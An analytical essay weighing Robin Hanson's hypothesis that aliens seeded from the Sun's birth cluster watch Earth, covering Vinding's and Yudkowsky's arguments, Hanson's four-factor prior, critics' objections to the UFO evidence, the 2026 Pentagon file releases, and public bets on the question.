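Vinding has replied to Yudkowsky point by point. On surveillance, he suggests that larger craft might have more computing power or manoeuvre better. This is a weak answer, since a large computer could stay out of sight in space while tiny devices did the watching. Hanson agrees that advanced aliens could monitor us unseen, but he does not need Vinding's answer because, in his story, the siblings want us to see their craft.

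Vinding is more convincing when he argues that Yudkowsky's three cases leave out possibilities. Aliens might prefer to hide but accept being seen when they have something to gain. They might leave the Solar System intact to avoid the notice of other civilizations, or stay small because a large civilization is harder to hold together. Hanson's siblings do not fit Yudkowsky's cases either, since they have a rule against taking the Solar System apart and their strategy depends on being seen.

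Vinding also argues that we would not be here if visitors had consumed the Solar System, so we should ask only how the other possible visitors would behave. Suppose that 99 percent of the civilizations able to reach us would consume the Solar System, 0.9 percent would hide completely and 0.1 percent would let us glimpse them. Of those that would leave us alive, one in ten would then let us glimpse them, a hundred times the original share. Hanson needs this larger share for his estimate that UFO-like behaviour has a chance of at least ten percent.

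But ruling out destructive visitors does not raise the odds of glimpsed visitors against no visitors. In the example, those odds are still only a thousandth of the original odds of any visit. Yudkowsky's expectation that most aliens would consume the Solar System therefore still counts against the hypothesis, because if he is right, the siblings would be less likely to adopt a rule against expansion.

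Vinding proposes several other motives for aliens to show themselves occasionally. They might test our reactions, as biologists do with animals, or slowly get us used to them, as researchers do with wild primates. They might also step in to prevent a nuclear war that would spoil their study of a young civilization. These motives show that Yudkowsky's list of goals is too short, but each must also explain why aliens would choose visible craft over something less conspicuous. Superintelligent aliens could presumably disable a missile without hovering over it. Getting us used to them better explains visible craft, but in that case the encounters should become clearer over time.

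In an essay on distant probes, Vinding gives a broader motive. Our descendants might send AI-driven probes to study young civilizations, partly to learn what sort of equals they could meet later and partly to stop the young ones from catching up. If one civilization studied a thousand others at our stage, only one in 1,001 would be doing the studying, so we should think we are more likely to be among those being watched. The argument makes watchers seem less absurd and gives them a reason to restrain us much like the one Hanson proposes. It explains the glimpses less well, because Vinding's probes are "almost never visible" and are not particularly meant to be.

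Yudkowsky's point about status is the hardest for Hanson to answer. Vinding replies that the siblings want only to show their power gradually, without causing panic or hatred, rather than to gain as much status as possible. This answers the suggestion that they could rewrite our brains, since doing so would defeat the purpose of winning our free consent, but it doesn't show that the displays work. In *My Awkward Inference* (29 April 2023), Hanson writes that elites, especially in science and technology, have ridiculed alien explanations of UFOs for seventy years. Those are the people who would build our starships. Aliens who have waited millions of years might not mind waiting another century, but they need to persuade us before we start to expand, which could be soon.

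Readers of Hanson's blog have suggested plainer ways for the aliens to make their point, including a mothership over New York and a sign on Mars asking us not to leave the Solar System. A mothership might frighten people into hating the aliens. The idea of a sign is harder to dismiss, because it would reveal only the rule, which Hanson expects us to work out anyway, and people couldn't question it to learn more. Hanson could reply that people resent orders from outsiders, but a clear warning would make the siblings less likely to need the force they plan to use if we disobey.

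### Keeping everyone at home

All of this assumes that the siblings have kept their rule for more than 100 million years, the period given in *Our Alien Stalkers*. Hanson calls this impressive, since one small group could have ended it by slipping away unseen. He also doubts that a civilization could govern itself as a whole once it had colonies around other stars. His siblings avoid that difficulty by having only outposts, but an outpost around another star could become a colony.

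In *Beware General Visible Prey* (2015), Hanson used a similar argument against a scenario the novelist Charles Stross had imagined, in which a hostile civilization releases self-copying probes to destroy every young civilization they find. Hanson objected that this would not be stable. Some of the destroyers would eventually try to grow rapidly in the space they controlled, and once one group had grown enough, the others could hardly stop it. The siblings' agents would face the same temptation, with their government thousands of light years away.

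Hanson's best defence is that the siblings make few journeys, so the rule could survive a higher chance of rebellion on each one. If they sent only ten expeditions and rebellion was possible only on the way, each could have a 7 percent chance of rebelling and the rule would still have an even chance of surviving. But the expeditions have to wait at their destinations, perhaps for tens of millions of years. For the rule to have an even chance of lasting 100 million years, the chance of a successful escape across the whole civilization has to be below about one in 140 million per year, assuming it is the same every year. With a hundred outposts, the limit for each would be about one in 14 billion per year.

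Hanson suggests that the government could lower the risk by keeping its outposts dependent on supplies from home. Those supplies would have to be delivered across interstellar space for as long as the outposts lasted. An outpost that could repair and replace everything itself would be safer from accidents, but it would also have most of what it needed to start a colony.

Rot makes the rule even harder to believe in. Hanson uses rot to explain why the siblings' behaviour seems clumsy, and he thinks it might even give humans a long-shot chance of sending colonists past them unnoticed. But if their surveillance is that poor, their own rebels have had 100 million years to exploit it.

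## How likely is it, and what do the critics say?

In his June 2021 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson sorts explanations of the most puzzling UFO cases into four kinds: error, hoax, secret organizations on Earth, and aliens. A full comparison would need two numbers for each kind, its probability before considering the sightings (the prior) and the probability of the reports if it were true. Hanson estimates only the prior for aliens, the one number of the eight on which he claims expertise.

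He gives each of four events a chance of at least 10 percent, assuming that the earlier ones on the list have happened:

1. Life from elsewhere reached Earth in the Sun's birth cluster.
2. A sibling star produced a long-lived advanced civilization long before now.
3. That civilization keeps itself from expanding, wants to stop its siblings from expanding, and came here long ago to do so.
4. While it waits, it causes or allows encounters like those in UFO reports.

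Multiplying the four chances gives one in 10,000. The events depend on one another, but the multiplication is valid because each chance assumes the earlier events happened. Hanson treats the result as a minimum. In a 2026 post he puts the prior between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The higher figure corresponds to about 18 percent for each event.

Small changes in the guesses change the product a lot. The last column below gives the likelihood ratio needed to make aliens as likely as not, which is how many times better the alien theory would have to predict the evidence than its rivals do.

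| Chance given to the four events | Prior | Likelihood ratio for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% each | 0.0016 (1 in 625) | about 620 |
| 10% each | 1 in 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| 5% each | 1 in 160,000 | about 160,000 |
| 10% for two, 1% for two | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |

The conclusion therefore depends on whether 10 percent is a minimum. For the first event it looks high, because most estimates of rock transfer fall far short of what Eden requires. Someone who gives the most favourable estimates a 10 percent chance of being right could defend the figure as a best guess, but not as a minimum.

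The four factors also cover only one way aliens could be here. In *Point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky on UFOs*, Vinding goes further than in his earlier essay and judges visitors from other galaxies significantly more likely than siblings. If he is right, the prior for alien visitors of any kind is higher than the product of Hanson's factors, and siblings account for only a small part of it.

### How many older siblings should there be?

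Hanson does not show how he arrived at a 10 percent chance of an older sibling civilization, but a rough calculation, not his, shows what it would require. The expected number of older civilizations is the number of seeded siblings, *S*, times *q*, here the chance that each produced a lasting civilization before now. When *Sq* is small, it is also roughly the chance of at least one. For a 10 percent chance with a thousand seeded planets, *q* would have to be about one in 10,000. If life reached only 33 siblings, as in the slow-rock estimate for a cluster of ten thousand stars, *q* would have to be about one in 300.

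One in 10,000 is a high chance of completing every step from the first microbes to a lasting civilization. In the grabby aliens model, there is one grabby civilization per thousand galaxies like ours, or about one per 300 billion habitable planets. If one seeded planet in 10,000 gets through the later steps, only about one planet in 30 million can have received life. Most of the great filter would then lie before life reached the cluster, as the hypothesis requires.

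If the filter instead divides evenly, with odds of about one in 550,000 before the seeding and the same after it, a thousand siblings would have a 0.2 percent chance of including an older civilization. Hanson's prior would then fall to about one in half a million. People could only find themselves on a planet that made it through the filter, so our own existence does little to settle which division is right unless one accepts the self-indication assumption.

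### One behaviour among many

The fourth 10 percent drew the most complaints. Many of Hanson's readers could not think of a goal that half-hiding would serve well. One of them argued that if we have no idea what aliens want, we should give a very small probability to their showing themselves in glimpses, because that is one of a huge number of things they might do. Even odds may be reasonable when a question has two possible answers, but this one has many more.

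Hanson replied that human societies also seem to harm themselves, for example by fighting wars and no longer having children. Individuals often behave in ways that make sense only as signals to other people. He argued that if we have trouble explaining ourselves, we should not be confident about the detailed behaviour of an alien civilization.

That is a good reason not to put the probability near zero, but it doesn't favour glimpses over any other strange behaviour. The right figure depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Visitors could hide completely, show themselves openly or do something in between, and 10 percent for everything in between is a modest claim. The economist Scott Sumner, commenting on Econlib, put the odds that intelligent life is visiting Earth at one in 100 and the odds that the UFOs people see are its spacecraft at one in 1,000, which implies the same figure.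 Vinding thinks that nearby aliens who hide successfully may deserve a prior of 1 to 10 percent or more, and that aliens who mostly hide are too similar to them to be extremely unlikely.

However, UFO reports are much more specific than "something in between". They describe silent objects with simple shapes and extreme accelerations, which have left no message and no clear photograph in eighty years. If the 10 percent covers every kind of partial hiding, the alien theory predicts these particular reports only weakly, so they make it less likely relative to error or hoax. Hanson can use either the broad description or the narrow one, as long as he uses the same one for the prior and the evidence.

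The story has still changed some minds. One commenter wrote that it raised their estimate about a hundredfold, though the new figure was still well below 1 percent.

### Is it like a murder charge?

In the 2026 post, Hanson compares his prior with the prior for a murder charge. He estimates that about one death in 1,000 is a murder and that about 1,000 of the victim's associates might have committed it, so the prior probability that a particular person murdered a particular victim is about one in a million. Courts still convict people of murder, often on testimony, so Hanson argues that testimony should also be able to overcome odds of 10,000 to one against his hypothesis.

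The comparison with murder does show that a low prior doesn't settle the matter by itself. But anyone can check the base rate for murder, because police record murders every year. Nobody has a base rate for alien visits, and Hanson got his figure by multiplying four guesses.

Trials also tend to have better evidence than Hanson allows. A commenter pointed out that the marks on a bullet would match a random gun far less than once in a million tries. A murder trial also usually begins with a body, and no UFO case has an equivalent. Once a pathologist has established that somebody killed the victim, the prosecution no longer has to overcome the first factor of 1,000 and only has to identify the killer.

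### How good are the sightings?

Hanson thinks the best UFO cases could be strong enough to overcome a prior of one in 10,000. He considers the dozen most solid ones good enough to meet our usual standards for testimony, since they involve groups of witnesses or professional observers, sometimes with photographs or radar. He rates them far above the best field reports of ball lightning, which most scientists accept. He thinks hoaxes and aliens are the two most likely explanations for the hardest cases.

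The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), writing in *Epistemics*, objects to the way Hanson rules out error. In *My Awkward Inference*, Hanson counts more than 100,000 reports since 1940 and guesses that at least a thousand are both dramatic and hard to explain. He writes that error can account for only a modest fraction of that thousand, and his advice to anyone who has looked and disagrees is "Pay more attention?" Thorstad finds no argument in this, and no reason to believe in UFOs while dismissing ghosts and Bigfoot. His criticism doesn't affect the four-factor prior, but it counts against Hanson's conclusion, which depends on error being a very poor explanation of the best cases.

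Error is a better explanation than it first appears because Hanson's best dozen cases come from a large collection of reports. Suppose that honest mistakes produce a case as convincing as these only once in 10,000 reports. Then 100,000 reports would still include about ten such cases, without any aliens. This makes the cases weaker evidence than they would be in court, where the defendant isn't chosen by searching 100,000 deaths for the most suspicious one.

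Several weaker cases could in principle combine into strong evidence. Ten independent sightings, each three times more likely if aliens are here, would give a combined ratio of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But real sightings aren't fully independent, because witnesses have seen the same films and instruments of the same type share the same faults. Every sighting that investigators have explained should also lower the ratio.

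Frohlich, Christov-Moore and Reggente (2025), in *Predictive processing frameworks for perception can explain recent drone sightings*, describe how thousands of honest, healthy people can be wrong at once. From 18 November 2024, the FBI received more than 5,000 reports of mysterious drones over New Jersey. Federal agencies concluded that many were ordinary aircraft, and very few turned out to be drones. A light in the night sky appears as a point without shape or surroundings, so it could be metres or light years away. An airliner that seems to be over the town may be 50 kilometres away. The brain fills in what it expects to see, and phone cameras lose more detail because they handle dim light badly. This explains many reports, but it works less well when trained observers describe a solid object close by in daylight.

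Sceptics also ask why pictures of UFOs have not improved. Phones and dashboard cameras have given us much better records of meteors and landslides, which are also rare and unpredictable. A commenter asked the AI model Claude for the dozen most compelling UFO cases, and those it listed dated from 1947 to 2004, before most people carried a camera. Vinding cites a later case, from 2019, in which two radar systems and an infrared camera tracked objects near the USS Omaha.

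The blurriness of UFO pictures doesn't favour aliens over mistaken sightings. Aliens may be keeping their distance as our cameras get better, but we would also expect blurred pictures if people were mistaking ordinary objects for UFOs, because nobody counts a picture as a UFO once it is sharp enough to show a balloon.

### The case for taking aliens seriously

Some philosophical work defends studying the alien hypothesis without asserting that it is true. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, argues that alien visitors would contradict no established science, so evidence for them need not be extraordinary. Thorstad holds that it must be, following Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Whether the evidence is called "extraordinary" matters less once the prior has a number, since a likelihood ratio of 10,000 is a demanding standard either way.

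Lane also defends witnesses, citing research on memory which suggests that people who are confident from the start and haven't been prompted are usually accurate. His main example comes from November 2004, when the US Navy cruiser Princeton tracked objects moving erratically over the Pacific during an exercise with the carrier Nimitz. Four aviators in two jets saw a smooth, white, wingless object, 40 to 50 feet long, in clear daylight before it shot out of sight. Another jet filmed an object in infrared soon afterwards. Lane argues that it would take several unrelated mistakes to explain all this.

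The most spectacular detail, a radar return that fell 28,000 feet in 0.78 seconds (an average of about 11 km/s), is also the least believable. A solid object moving that fast through the lower atmosphere should glow like a meteor and produce a violent shock wave, and Lane mentions neither. The returns may not have come from a single object. When Lane wrote, the Navy had published none of the radar data and only part of the video, so nobody outside the Navy could check.

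Lane argues that secret human technology becomes a worse explanation as a case gets older, because secrets come out. In his example, he starts with a 99 percent probability of secret technology and a 1 percent probability of aliens. He assumes that any secret device would become public within 30 years, with the chance of disclosure growing steadily over that time. After 20 years without disclosure, he puts the probability of aliens at 67 percent, but the correct figure is about 3 percent. Going 20 years without disclosure is three times as likely if the explanation is aliens as if it is secret technology, so it raises the odds of aliens only from 1 to 99 to 3 to 99.

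Lane's article also supports alien visitors in general more than it supports panspermia siblings. He thinks complex life arises easily and sees little evidence for hard steps. If he is right, the galaxy should have many civilizations that share no ancestry with us, and a visitor could come from one of them without life having spread from Eden.

Hanson's other leading explanation, a hoax, also has problems. He does not believe that scattered amateurs could have produced the best cases, so the hoax would have to be an organized deception lasting some 75 years. When commenters called this impossible, he answered that 10,000 people kept the code-breaking at Bletchley Park secret for 30 years, and 20,000 kept the US National Security Agency secret for 15. But both secrets lasted less than half as long as the hoax would have, and neither was nearly as interesting as aliens.

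### The files released in 2026

In February 2026 President Trump directed the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, to declassify its unresolved UFO records. The first batch, released in May, held 120 documents, 28 videos and 14 images, according to The Next Web. Most of the footage shows white objects that infrared cameras had tracked since 2020. Officials had blacked out parts of two-thirds of the documents. By 20 November the department had published eight batches. *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files* (Richardson, 2026) describes the latest, which includes a 1952 CIA report on hundreds of "flying saucer" sightings and a video of an object near a Navy vessel in the Middle East.

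Brown (2026) reported in *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files* that the Pentagon's UFO office had found no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial beings or technology in any case, although hundreds of cases remained unresolved.

Those unresolved cases are weak evidence for either side. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon begins release of UAP files*, the collection consists of cases that the government could not settle, possibly because it had too little data. A collection chosen that way would be full of mysteries whether or not aliens were here. A clear film or a piece of a craft would have been stronger evidence. The absence of both counts against the idea that the government has proof and is willing to publish it, but someone who believes in a cover-up would expect such evidence to be missing.

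### Suspicions and wagers

Another criticism is about Hanson himself. A blog post on "tool bias" uses him as its example of how experts go wrong when the data are poor, by preferring explanations they can analyze with their own methods. Economists study incentives, strategy and coordination, which are all central to a plan by aliens to tame us or a conspiracy that has lasted for decades, but irrelevant to camera faults and misjudged distances.

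Hanson dismisses error more quickly than any other explanation, which fits the pattern. This is a reason to prefer someone else's judgement on how often pilots and radar operators make mistakes, though Hanson may still be right. His quick dismissal of error has little bearing on the prior probability, where his methods are the relevant ones.

Several people have bet on the question. In 2021, Hanson paid the economist Bryan Caplan $10. If Caplan ever becomes convinced that aliens have visited Earth during the two men's lifetimes, he owes Hanson $10,000, plus 5 percent for each year since the bet. The bet ends if either man dies. According to Econlib, Caplan would like to see the aliens in person but would settle for technology he cannot imagine humans making, or for long, high-quality video confirmed by several respected news outlets. Hanson breaks even if the chance of Caplan becoming convinced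 is about one in 1,000, which is the top of Hanson's range for the prior. One commenter thought Hanson should have staked at least $500 to show he was serious.

Yudkowsky staked far more, betting $150,000 against $1,000 that past sightings would not turn out within five years to have a "worldview-shattering origin", according to *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Why UFOs are not Aliens*. The bet covers only UFOs seen before 19 July 2023, and origins other than aliens would also count. Skeptic reports that the astronomer Avi Loeb more recently accepted a $1,000 bet from the magazine's publisher, Michael Shermer, on whether proof of aliens will be public by 2030.

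Yudkowsky's odds break even at a probability of about 0.7 percent, several times higher than the top of Hanson's range, so someone who accepted Hanson's prior but gave the sightings no weight as evidence could have taken Yudkowsky's side. Someone who thinks aliens are probably here could also have declined to bet against him, because they would win only if proof arrived within five years.
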